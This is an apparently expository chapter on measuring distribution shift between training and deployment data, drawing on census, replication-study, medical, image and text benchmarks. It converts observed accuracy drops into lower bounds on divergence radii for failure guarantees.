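Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict income on Californian data and tested it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell from 81.4% to about 72%. They attribute 89% of the drop to a change in Y given X, meaning that similar people earn different amounts in the two places, and the rest to a different mix of people. The share earning over $50,000 is 41.1% in California and 10.6% in Puerto Rico.

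Liu and colleagues also looked for the groups whose outcomes changed most. They fitted one model to each place on the shared mix, then trained a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed. The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, business, law and education. These jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added English proficiency from the census files. The model then scored 81.5% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, and most of the loss disappeared.

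This result is a problem for any attempt to predict failure from a single distance, because adding a column can never bring two distributions closer together, yet here it reduced the loss by about four fifths. It also shows that whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on which columns are recorded. A difference in language skills is a conditional shift when the data has no language column, and becomes a covariate shift once one is added. The added column brought no significant improvement when the model moved from California to South Dakota.

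The table gives seven examples that Liu and colleagues chose for variety. The accuracies are XGBoost's averages over ten runs. The shares come from a separate calculation, in which the total accuracy drops differ from those in the table by up to about three points. The last column is the smallest chi-squared divergence consistent with the change in accuracy.

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy | Share of loss due to Y given X | χ² at least |
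|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 81.4% to 71.7% | 89% | 0.06 |
| Same address as last year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 80.0% to 71.2% | 82% | 0.05 |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 86.5% to 73.0% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 85.8% to 70.1% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 86.6% to 65.4% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 79.0% to 71.6% | 13% | 0.03 |
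| Income | Younger to older Californians (artificial) | 92.6% to 81.6% | 0% | 0.18 |

The base rates give a minimum of 0.38 for California to Puerto Rico. The errors alone give 0.06, slightly below the 0.075 that ResNet-152's errors give for ImageNetV2. They would make moving a model to another economy look like a smaller shift than re-collecting photographs from the same website.

### How common are large conditional shifts?

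Twelve of the 22 settings take a model trained on census data from one state and test it on 50 others, which makes 600 moves. XGBoost lost more than five points of accuracy in 283 of them, and in 255 of those most of the loss came from changes in Y given X. These results are a better guide to how often shifts between states do harm than TableShift's 15 tasks, because Liu and colleagues tested every target state. The frequency of harm still depends on the task and the source state. On the income task with California as the source, XGBoost lost more than five points in only 14 of 50 moves.

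Liu and colleagues also report that shifts in Y given X account for over half of the loss in 87% of the pairs that lost more than eight points in the seven main settings. Their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same quantity. However, shifts in the inputs account for most of the loss in the two settings that move forward in time and in three of the four accident settings.

The two benchmarks point to different causes of the gaps. Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift causes most of the gap that source accuracy and label shift don't explain. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between the covariate and concept distances. That correlation depends almost entirely on two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions, and neither distance isolates a change in Y given X. DISDE compares outcomes at similar inputs, so it gives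 stronger evidence on this question, at least for census and traffic data.

Studies report different results on how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two across tasks and models. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each on fixed pairs of places, and found that a straight line fits the relationship well only when a change in the inputs causes the loss of accuracy. The R² is 0.84 for the artificial age shift and 0.75 for New York over time, but 0.19 for California to Puerto Rico. These findings are compatible. Hard tasks tend to stay hard after a shift, which produces a correlation across tasks, but within one task, higher source accuracy may still be a poor predictor of higher target accuracy.

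DISDE divides a loss of accuracy into parts, but does not measure how much of the KL divergence or any other distance comes from changes in Y given X. Its result applies to one model, and increases in error for some people can cancel decreases for others. It also gives little information about kinds of people who exist in only one of the two places, because the shared distribution leaves them out. The method attributes any change in Y given X among them to the inputs.

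### Input distances and the safety of a radius

A distance between inputs can even rank target regions in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues list the shares of four groups by sex and race in several states. The total variation distance from California in those shares is 0.05 for Puerto Rico and 0.28 for South Dakota. The distance in the share of people earning over $50,000 is 0.31 for Puerto Rico and 0.14 for South Dakota. Choosing between the two by demographic similarity would therefore favor Puerto Rico, where incomes differ more from California's. The four groups summarize the inputs crudely, and a distance over all nine columns might behave better, but it would still miss a conditional shift.

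A radius based on inputs alone is only larger than necessary when the inputs shift a lot without affecting the errors, but it is too small when the outcomes shift and the inputs hardly do. Even a small labelled sample from the target guards against too small a radius better than a larger unlabelled sample. Small labelled samples also help to improve the model. Adding labelled records for 250 Puerto Ricans to the training data improved the five algorithms that Liu and colleagues tried, and the improvement was larger when all 250 came from the groups whose outcomes had changed most.

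Newer models still have this problem. TabPFN v2 is a neural network that learns from large numbers of synthetic tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested it on data from both TableShift and WhyShift in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*. They recommend it for small datasets with balanced classes under covariate shift, but report that its performance degrades substantially under concept shift. For general use, they still recommend tree-based models. This advice depends on the type of shift and includes no threshold for its size. It is also hard to follow before deployment, because distinguishing the two types requires labels from the setting where the model will be used.

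## How large are shifts between sites that repeat the same study?

Groups of psychology laboratories have repeated the same experiments with the same materials, trying to change only the participants. These projects resemble the rebuilt image test sets more than the census and traffic comparisons, where nobody tried to match the places. The psychology projects measure a shift in an estimated effect instead of an error rate, but both are averages over a distribution, so the same arithmetic applies.

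### Predicting one site from another

In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analyze two projects that repeated the same studies at many sites. In Many Labs 1, laboratories volunteered to test 13 findings at 36 sites. One was that people choose differently when a problem is framed as gains rather than losses. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 groups of participants. The project's leader invited laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original finding, so shifts between these laboratories should be small. Jin and colleagues count 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites across the two projects.

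For each hypothesis, every ordered pair of sites served as one test, with the first site as the source and the second as the target. Each method could use all the source data but only the characteristics of the target participants, such as political ideology, gender, age, education and income. It had to give a 95% prediction interval for the target site's estimated effect. Coverage is the share of pairs for which the interval contains that estimate.

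Intervals that assume no shift are centred on the source estimate and allow only for sampling noise. Their coverage was below 95% in both projects, so the distributions differ even when laboratories follow the same protocol.

Intervals that assume pure covariate shift also had too little coverage. Jin and colleagues built them by reweighting the source participants to match the characteristics of the target participants. They tried entropy balancing, which only reweights, and a doubly robust estimator, which adds a model of how the outcome depends on the characteristics. Coverage was sometimes lower than with no adjustment, because these methods underestimate the uncertainty that remains after reweighting. Reweighting did not reliably bring the source estimates closer to the target ones either. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result from welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in participants'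 characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

### Two shifts on one scale

Jin and colleagues found that covariate shift was larger than conditional shift once they put both on the same scale, although the above seems to suggest the opposite.

Let ϕ be one participant's contribution to the estimate. If a share π of participants receives the treatment, ϕ is Y/π for a treated participant and −Y/(1 − π) for an untreated one, and its average is the treatment effect. (In some Pipeline studies without a control group, ϕ is simply Y.) Let ϕ_P(X) be the average of ϕ at the source site among people with characteristics X. The change in the effect then has two parts:

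effect at Q − effect at P = (E_Q[ϕ_P(X)] − E_P[ϕ_P(X)]) + E_Q[ϕ − ϕ_P(X)].

The part in round brackets comes from a different mix of people, and the last term comes from similar people responding differently. Each part depends on the strength of the shift and on how much the effect varies in the direction of the shift. Jin and colleagues divide by a standard deviation to isolate the strength:

- Relative conditional shift = E_Q[ϕ − ϕ_P(X)] / sd_P(ϕ − ϕ_P(X)).
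- Relative covariate shift = |E_Q[ϕ_P(X)] − E_P[ϕ_P(X)]| / sd_P(ϕ_P(X)).

The covariate ratio is unstable when the characteristics hardly predict the effect, because its denominator is then close to zero. They therefore replace it with the typical shift in the characteristics themselves, t_X. With L uncorrelated characteristics,

t_X = √((1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ)).

For example, if the averages of five characteristics differ between two sites by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, t_X is √(0.19/5) = 0.195.

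Suppose ϕ has a standard deviation of 2 and the characteristics explain 1% of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rest about 2. If both shifts have the same strength, 0.1, the covariate shift changes the effect by 0.02 and the conditional shift by 0.2, so more than 90% of the change comes from the conditional shift. This may also apply to the census data, where changes in Y given X accounted for most of the large losses in accuracy.

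For most pairs of sites, the covariate measure was larger than the conditional one. The two also tended to rise together, and both were usually larger between an American and a foreign site than between two American sites. Covariate shift can be measured before anyone knows the target outcomes, so it can serve as a rough upper limit on the conditional shift. When Jin and colleagues left out the standardization or used the unstable ratio, the pattern disappeared or the resulting intervals became much wider.

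Both measures also give lower bounds on the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared change in any average, divided by the variance under P, is at most χ²(Q‖P). For uncorrelated quantities the squares add up, so

χ²(Q‖P) ≥ L·t_X² + (relative conditional shift)².

If the conditional shift in the five-characteristic example is 0.1, chi-squared is at least 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20. This bound holds for the true values, but estimates from small samples are too high. With 100 participants at each site, the estimated t_X is about √(2/100) = 0.14 even when the two populations are identical.

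### A shift without a direction

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shift, meant for the many small, unintended differences between laboratories trying to run the same study. They divide the population into M groups of equal probability, defined by observed characteristics X and unobserved ones U. They multiply each group's probability by its own random positive weight W, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The weights are independent, so the shift favours no direction.

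As M and the sample sizes grow in proportion, the difference between the two sites' averages of any quantity ψ becomes normally distributed around zero, with variance

(1/n_P + 1/n_Q)·Var(ψ) + δ²·Var(E[ψ | X, U]), where δ² = Var(W)/(M·E[W]²).

The published theorem has E[W²] in place of Var(W), but that can't be right, because equal weights would then produce a shift.

An error rate is the average of a quantity that is 1 for errors and 0 otherwise, so we can apply the model to the 5% error rate from before. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, with errors for everyone in 50 of them and for nobody else, and the weights have mean 1 and variance 0.1. The chi-squared divergence between the new and old populations is then about 0.1.

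- In the worst case at that distance, the error rate rises to 0.05 + √(0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 11.9%.
- In the random model, the new error rate is about 5% times the average weight of the 50 failing groups. Its standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points, so about 95% of such shifts leave the error rate between 4.6% and 5.4%.

For the failure rate to reach 11.9%, the 50 failing groups would need an average weight of 2.4, which is over 30 standard deviations from the mean. In the worst case, the whole distance goes toward making failures more common. A random shift spreads the same distance over about 1,000 independent directions, only one of which changes the failure rate, so the typical change is smaller than the worst-case change by a factor of √M, here about 32.

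The difference between the typical change and the worst case is larger still for a rare failure. If a one-in-a-million failure lies entirely within one group, its rate is multiplied by that group's weight and typically changes by about a third. In the worst case at the same distance, the rate rises to 0.0003, about 300 times the original. But the replication studies give little evidence for the random model for rare failures, because they measure averages over all participants. A real change could easily fall on the one small group that contains the failures.

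The model also implies that we cannot infer the radius from observed changes in averages. Those changes depend on δ, whereas chi-squared is about M·δ². With 100,000 groups and a weight variance of 10, δ would still be 0.01, as in the example, and the error rate would typically change just as little, but chi-squared would be 10 and the worst-case error rate 74%.

Conditional shift is often smaller than covariate shift because treatment is assigned at random, by something like a coin flip with the same odds at every site. Suppose half of the participants are treated, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of ϕ is then about 4, of which only 0.25 depends on who the participants are. With large samples, a random covariate shift of strength δ typically changes the effect by 0.5δ, whereas a conditional shift of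 the same strength would change it by about 2δ.

### Coverage and width of the intervals

To use the pattern for prediction, Jin and colleagues take the reweighted source estimate plus or minus t_X times the estimated standard deviation of ϕ − ϕ_P(X). If the reweighted estimate is 0.5, that standard deviation is 2 and t_X is 0.195, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89. This assumes that conditional shift is no stronger than covariate shift. They also tried replacing the limits of −1 and 1 on the ratio of the two shifts with limits estimated from other hypotheses at the same sites.

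They compared these intervals with worst-case bounds over a KL ball centred on the reweighted source distribution, which restricts only conditional shift. They set the ball's radius at the 99th percentile of the KL divergences estimated across pairs of sites. The article shows coverage and width in bar charts without stating percentages, and it does not report the radius.

| Assumption | Information about outcomes at target sites | Coverage (target 95%) | Width |
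|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | Too low | Not described in the text |
| Covariate shift only | None | Too low, sometimes below the row above | Not described in the text |
| Worst case in a KL ball | Outcomes for the pairs being tested | Reaches the target | Much wider than the next two rows |
| Conditional shift no stronger than covariate shift | None | Reaches the target for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the worst case |
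| Ratio of the shifts as in other hypotheses | Outcomes for other hypotheses | Close to the target | Close to that of an ideal method that knows the true ratios |

The worst-case intervals have an unrealistic advantage, because their radius is set using target outcomes that a real user wouldn't have. They also have a disadvantage, because a single radius large enough for nearly every pair is too large for most pairs, while t_X is measured separately for each one. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra width comes from assuming the worst direction, but it does show that a KL radius chosen to cover past shifts can lead to very cautious predictions, even for careful replications.

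Theory does not guarantee 95% coverage for the range from −1 to 1. Jin and colleagues suggest that the ratio of conditional to covariate shift is roughly normal, with 0.75 as a reasonable standard deviation. Such a variable lies between −1 and 1 only 82% of the time, so the observed coverage suggests that most ratios vary less than this normal variable would.

### Where the pattern may not hold

Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these replications, where experimenters try to keep everything the same and shifts arise from unintended factors. They give several cases where the claim could fail.

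If researchers use quotas to make the distributions of age, gender and education identical at every site, t_X is close to zero however much the unobserved characteristics differ. The method would then give an interval that is too narrow, and Jin and colleagues suggest that a worst-case analysis may be needed. If researchers change the materials or the procedure, the effects at the two sites may not be the same quantity.

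Jin and colleagues also tested sites that researchers had deliberately chosen to be different, using 13 groups of online and offline participants and four hypotheses. Assuming no shift or only covariate shift again gave coverage below 95%. The covariate measure was again larger than the conditional one for most pairs, by a wider margin than before. Intervals that used the range from −1 to 1 reached 95% coverage and were narrower than the worst-case ones, but much wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues suggest that choosing sites for diversity mainly varies the characteristics that researchers can see, so the covariate shift overstates the conditional shift. The reverse could probably happen too, for instance if two hospitals have similar patients but record diagnoses differently.

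The pattern may also be weaker for the failure rate of a predictive model, because random assignment plays no part in whether the model fails. If failure depends only on the characteristics of the case, observed and unobserved, the random model predicts conditional shifts as strong as covariate shifts. With many characteristics, the ratio would then lie between −1 and 1 only about two thirds of the time, and a 95% interval would run from about −2 to 2. A model's next users aren't chosen at random either. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model because its patients are unusual, the shift is systematic rather than random.

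### The smallest shift that overturns a finding

The worst case is still useful for estimating how large a shift a finding can withstand. In the Oregon lottery for health insurance, Spini found that a KL shift of 0.327 nats in six personal characteristics could eliminate the reduction in out-of-pocket expenses. Gupta and Rothenhäusler proposed a related measure, the s-value, which indicates how easily a distribution shift, measured in KL divergence, can overturn an estimate.

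The nearest distribution that cancels an effect has a simple form. Each kind of person keeps their original probability multiplied by exp(−λ × effect), rescaled to add up to 1, with λ just large enough to bring the average effect down to the chosen threshold. Spini gives an example with three income groups that make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the participants and have effects of 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2.4. To lower it to 1.8, the nearest distribution has shares of 49.1%, 21.8% and 29.1%. (He gives its KL divergence as 0.296, but these shares give 0.249.)

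The next table gives the critical shift for seven outcomes of the lottery. The last column counts the states, including the District of Columbia, whose eligible population is within that distance of the experiment. The distances again leave out smoking, so the counts are optimistic.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Critical KL shift (standard error) | States closer than this, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
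| Outpatient visits | 0.062 | 0.424 (0.152) | 30 |
| Out-of-pocket expenses | −0.058 | 0.327 (0.102) | 24 |
| Outstanding medical debt | −0.052 | 0.310 (0.103) | 22 |
| Mammograms | 0.057 | 0.173 (0.060) | 5 |
| Cholesterol tests | 0.036 | 0.158 (0.073) | 3 |
| Diabetes tests | 0.028 | 0.128 (0.053) | 1 |
| Prescriptions | 0.026 | 0.054 (0.046) | 0 |

Effects of similar size can differ in how robust they are. The effects on mammograms and out-of-pocket expenses are almost equally large, but the critical shift for mammograms is about half as big. The effect on mammograms varies more between people, so a modest change in who takes part matters more.

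The median distance among the 51 populations is 0.36 (California), and six distances exceed 1. Small samples inflate KL estimates, which may partly explain the extreme values for Wyoming (1.54) and Vermont (1.61), the two least populous states. If smoking adds 20% to each distance, the number of states below 0.327 falls from 24 to 19.

Shifts of this size can be detected with small samples. Spini simulated a test of whether a sample comes from the experiment's population, with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting the difference 80% of the time required 116 people from Oregon's eligible population, 78 from Texas's and 41 from California's. A shift of 0.327 should therefore be detectable with about 50 people, though the test is only approximate in such small samples because the six yes-or-no characteristics have 64 possible combinations.

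The nearest distribution that cancels an effect can also be odd. For out-of-pocket expenses, the share of smokers falls from 63.5% to 53.8%, and no other characteristic changes by more than about five percentage points. If the characteristics were independent, these changes would add up to a KL divergence of only about 0.04. Most of the 0.327 therefore seems to come from changes in how the characteristics combine, which give more weight to the people whom the insurance helped least.

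A shift of the same size in a random direction would typically change the effect by roughly 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the worst case. The shares of 64 combinations can change in 63 independent directions, which reduces the typical effect of a random shift to about 1/√63 of the worst case. Real differences between states are not random. One state may have an older population and another a more urban one, so the true change could be anywhere between these values or in the opposite direction.

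Spini's guarantee also holds only if people with the same characteristics respond in the same way everywhere. The replication projects are evidence against this, since reweighting on similar characteristics did not account for the differences between laboratories that used the same protocol. For a state closer than 0.327, the guarantee therefore covers differences in the mix of people but not, for example, differences in what hospitals charge uninsured patients.

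## How far apart are the domains in image, text and medical benchmarks?

Hospitals, wildlife cameras and news sites each collect data in their own way, unlike laboratories that repeat a psychology study using a shared protocol. Machine-learning benchmarks combine such data and record the origin or date of each example. Most benchmarks report how much accuracy a model loses when the origin or date changes, but few studies measure how far apart the distributions are.

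### Hospitals, cameras and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets and calls each origin of the data a domain. A domain can be one of 5 hospitals that supplied images of lymph node tissue, one of 323 cameras that photograph wild animals, or one of 8,421 code repositories. In some datasets the target domains are new, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. In others the target is a group within the source data, such as online comments that mention a particular religion. If such a group makes up a share s of the source data, no event can become more than 1/s times as likely, so Γ is at most 1/s, but this limit doesn't apply to a new hospital.

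*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does the same for shifts over time. It has six tasks built from five datasets, and models train on earlier years and are tested on later ones. One task is to predict the gender of pupils in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. Others use hospital records, satellite images, news headlines and the titles of research papers.

The coin calculation gives the smallest radius consistent with the change in failure rate:

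| Task and target | Source rate | Target rate | TV at least | χ² at least | KL at least | Γ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue image (Camelyon17), new hospital | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.229 | 0.83 | 0.240 | 4.4 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 0.246 | 0.321 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
| Gender in yearbook portrait, after 1970 | 0.020 | 0.205 | 0.185 | 1.74 | 0.310 | 10.2 |
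| Hospital readmission, 2014 onwards | 0.270 | 0.387 | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 1.4 |
| Topic of news headline, after 2015 | 0.206 | 0.296 | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 1.4 |
| Land use in satellite image, 2016–2017 | 0.419 | 0.459 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 1.1 |

The yearbook shift has a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.74, about 14 times the largest lower bound for the re-collected image sets. That figure averages over all the later years. In the worst period, accuracy fell to 63.1%, which implies a chi-squared of at least 6.2. The lower bound for the news headlines is smaller than the one for ImageNetV2. The tumour figures vary between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 points on the source and 6.4 on the target.

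These shifts are natural but probably larger than usual, because both teams kept only datasets on which performance falls substantially. Koh and colleagues list several that they excluded for this reason, including Yelp reviews across users and years and object recognition for self-driving cars across locations. In a 2021 summary of the project, Stanford AI Lab reports that the team also examined policing and computational biology. In those two areas and in driving, the team either saw no substantial drop or traced the differences to something other than the shift. The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average performance drop of 20%, but the six drops in its main comparison average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting values.

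Elapsed time is an unreliable proxy for distance. Performance on the hospital records and satellite images declined over time, but the yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

### Which gaps give a lower bound?

Koh and colleagues argue that, where possible, researchers should measure a performance gap by testing models on the same data. If wheat grows more densely in the target region, its ears are harder for any model to detect, so a lower score there does not show that training elsewhere caused the drop. For four of the ten datasets, they therefore compare a model trained on source data with one trained on a mixture of source and target data, and test both on the target. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with mixed training and 32.3% with source data alone.

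Comparing two models on one dataset is a sensible way to measure how much the wrong training data hurts performance, but it gives no lower bound on the distance between P and Q, because the data-processing inequality applies to one model on two datasets. Whether a failure guarantee holds also depends on how difficult the target data is. A model that misses more wheat in dense fields breaks its guarantee even if no other model could do better.

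Yao and colleagues used the same collection of satellite images but tested one model on both periods, and its average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.1%. The two benchmarks also divide the years differently, and only Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the worst region. Someone who read the 16-point gap as a total variation distance would get a radius four times as large as the 4-point gap supports.

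Some scores must be converted before they give a radius. For predicting deaths in hospital, Yao and colleagues report that the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.909 to 0.729. This area is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Because the comparison involves one patient from each group, the total variation distances for the two groups must add up to at least 0.18, so at least one group moved by 0.09 or more. A change in the death rate alone cannot lower this score. The score for the wildlife photographs, which fell from 47.0 to 31.0, cannot be converted this way because it is an average of F1 scores, not the probability of an event.

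### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, estimate distances directly and split each shift into two parts. They assume that some features of an input determine its label, such as the shape of an airplane, and that the others do not, such as its colour. Write z for the features that do not determine the label, p and q for their densities under P and Q, S for the values of z that are impossible under P or under Q, and T for the values that are possible under both. Then

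diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions of z. If it is 0.9, at least 80% of the target distribution lies where the source has zero probability, so KL, chi-squared and Γ are infinite. Correlation shift measures how much the relation between z and the label changes.

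To estimate the two shifts, Ye and colleagues first balance the classes, which removes label shift. They then train a network to tell source examples from target examples, given the image and its label. The network condenses each image into eight numbers, which serve as z. They fit smooth densities to z and approximate the integrals with 10,000 random points. The table gives the mean and standard error over five runs.

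| Dataset | What differs between source and target | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons or sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures or photographs | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| NICO | Settings of animals and vehicles (constructed) | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
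| CelebA | Relation of hair colour to gender (constructed) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNetV2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1. The method divides by a fitted density, so a few random points where that density is tiny can dominate the result.

The NICO estimate can be checked because Ye and colleagues built this version of the dataset and published the counts. The photographs show animals and vehicles on snow, in forests, on beaches and on grass. In the training data, 30 of the 820 snow photographs show animals, and in the target data 90 of 100 do. The share of animals in the other three settings changes by the same amount, up or down. With the setting as z, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86, while the estimate was 0.24. For CelebA, the counts give 0.44, and the estimate was 0.29. Both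 calculations assume that the image reveals z (the setting in NICO, gender in CelebA), which seems safe for most photographs. The estimates can therefore be far too low as well as too high.

ImageNetV2's value of 0.49 is much larger than the minimum total variation of 0.125 implied by classifier errors. It could reflect a real change in which images annotators accept for each class. But ImageNetV2 has only ten images for each of its 1,000 classes, and fitting a separate density to ten images probably inflates the estimate. Identical distributions gave 0.00 in the same experiments, but this would rule out inflation only if that test had equally few images per class.

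The choice of network also affects the estimates. On PACS, individual diversity estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with ResNet-18 and from 0.58 to 2.68 with EfficientNet-b3, another image classifier. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between networks, but their evidence is from Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, where comparing their smallest network with ResNet-18 gives a p-value of 0.66. Pooling the diversity estimates, which are all near zero, with the correlation estimates reproduces this p-value. The correlation estimates alone average 0.79 and 0.64 for the two networks, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

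These distances do not predict how well a model will do. Ye and colleagues write that the size of either shift "does not indicate the absolute level of difficulty for generalization". Of the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, Camelyon17 has the largest diversity shift and Office-Home the smallest, but models with standard training reached 94.7% accuracy on Camelyon17's target data and 63.3% on Office-Home's. Terra Incognita and PACS fall between them on distance, with accuracies of 42.6% and 81.5%. The accuracies are hard to compare because the datasets have between 2 and 65 classes. The source accuracies needed to compute a drop are also missing. The measures are meant to indicate which training methods suit a dataset. None of the specialised methods beat standard training on both kinds of shift.

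Ordinary distances between inputs were worse at detecting a shift in correlation. In Colored MNIST, colour goes with one group of digits in the source data and mostly with the other in the target. The Wasserstein distance between source and target was 0.08, compared with 0.06 when Ye and colleagues left the relation between colour and digit unchanged. On a version of this task with two training sets, standard training reached only 29.9% accuracy on the target, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

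### Camelyon17 in images and in errors

For tissue slides, the distance depends heavily on what we compare. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the colours vary between hospitals. Kulinski and Inouye trained a network to redraw a tissue image from one hospital in the style of another. The results suggest that each hospital stains its slides to its own consistent level, which is light at Hospital 1, for example. If the staining identifies the hospital, the images from two hospitals hardly overlap, so the total variation distance is near 1 and KL is infinite. The diversity shift of 1.07 is consistent with this but too noisy to prove it.

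Kulinski and Inouye present translated images but do not report a transport distance between the hospitals. A distance between raw pixels would mostly measure differences in how pink or purple the slides are.

The distance is much smaller in terms of a classifier's errors, and depends on the classifier:

| What we compare | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| The images, if staining identifies the hospital | close to 1 |
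| Errors of the standard model of Koh and colleagues | 0.229 |
| Errors of the standard model of Ye and colleagues | at most 0.053 |

The last value is based on the assumption that the model's error rate was no higher on the training hospitals than on the new one, where it was 5.3%. Ye and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which may be why their model performed so much better on the new hospital. Both teams used data from the same benchmark, so the distance between the hospitals was the same for both models.

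Neither team reports the distance in a model's last-layer features and labels, which must lie between the distance in its errors and the distance in the images. A total variation radius of 0.053 would cover the change in one standard classifier's errors at the new hospital but miss most of the change in the other's.

### Text from different sources

Counting words is an easy way to compare text domains. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested whether such comparisons predict a loss of performance. They computed 12 measures in 130 cases of moving a model from one kind of text to another, and correlated each measure with the drop in performance. The tasks were to label parts of speech, find names, and judge whether a text is positive or negative.

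They sort the measures into three families. Geometric measures compare vectors, or lists of numbers, that summarise each collection, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. Information-theoretic measures, such as KL, compare probability distributions. Higher-order measures compare means, covariances or other moments, or use the error of a classifier trained to tell the collections apart. The features were either word frequencies or contextual representations, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to each word based on the sentence around it.

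Higher-order measures on contextual representations predicted the drop in performance best. Plain measures on word frequencies were still reliable indicators, and they take minutes to compute. Kashyap and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Elsahar and Gallé as the closest to their own. Elsahar and Gallé also ran a correlation analysis, on sentiment and part-of-speech tagging, using a classifier-based distance and a variant of it, but they did not compare the range of measures in the literature.

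A measure that correlates with the drop in performance can rank new domains by risk, but it does not supply the radius for a guarantee. A KL divergence between word frequencies is measured per word, while a guarantee that covers whole documents needs a divergence per document. If words were independent, the divergence would add up over the length of the document, so 0.1 nats per word would become 20 nats for a 200-word review. Real words are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

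Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the higher-order measures, can also stay small while the probability of failure changes a lot. It is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over a chosen class of smooth functions. Total variation is the same kind of maximum over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Those include the function that equals 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise, which is usually not in the smooth class.

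The survey also covers only cases where the target text has no labels, so the measures miss any change in what words imply. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

Transport distances between texts mostly show how widely a shift is spread across words. Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments that mention women with comments that mention men, using the frequencies of about 30,000 words. Shifting only the average frequency of "man" removes 2.4% of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups, and shifting the averages of the ten words that reduce it most removes 2.8%. Changing the frequencies of ten words by a different amount in each comment removes 16.8%. Some of the remaining 83% may be sampling noise.

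### Users, dates and prompts for language models

A guarantee about a language model would require the distance from the prompts in an evaluation to the prompts that users send. The studies above do not measure this distance or compare prompts across user groups or months. They use reviews, comments, headlines, titles and code, and mostly test small models trained for a single task. The gaps they found may not carry over to large general-purpose models, which are trained on far more kinds of text.

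The closest evidence on differences between users comes from a WILDS task in which a model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. None of the test reviewers appear in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. With 100 reviews per person and no real differences between people, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 66%. The remaining 12-point gap suggests that individual users differ a good deal, which an average over many users hides.

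For differences over time, the headlines imply a total variation distance of at least 0.09. On paper titles, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%, which implies a distance of at least 0.08. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Lazaridou and others, in which language models were worse at predicting text written after their training period, and increasingly so the further ahead it was. Converting this loss of predictive accuracy into a distance between distributions would take further assumptions.

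According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), *BOSS* measures distances between language datasets with SimCSE, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. The same approach would work on prompts, but the vectors reflect general meaning and may miss the detail that makes a model fail, such as an unusual instruction in the middle of an ordinary request.

A simpler option is to count the prompts in each category. If coding requests make up 10% of the evaluation prompts and 30% of the prompts in use, total variation is at least 0.2, chi-squared at least 0.44 and KL at least 0.15 nats, whatever else differs. These minimums are larger than those for ImageNetV2, and they don't include changes within the coding requests.

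## Do radii that cover real shifts still give useful failure bounds?

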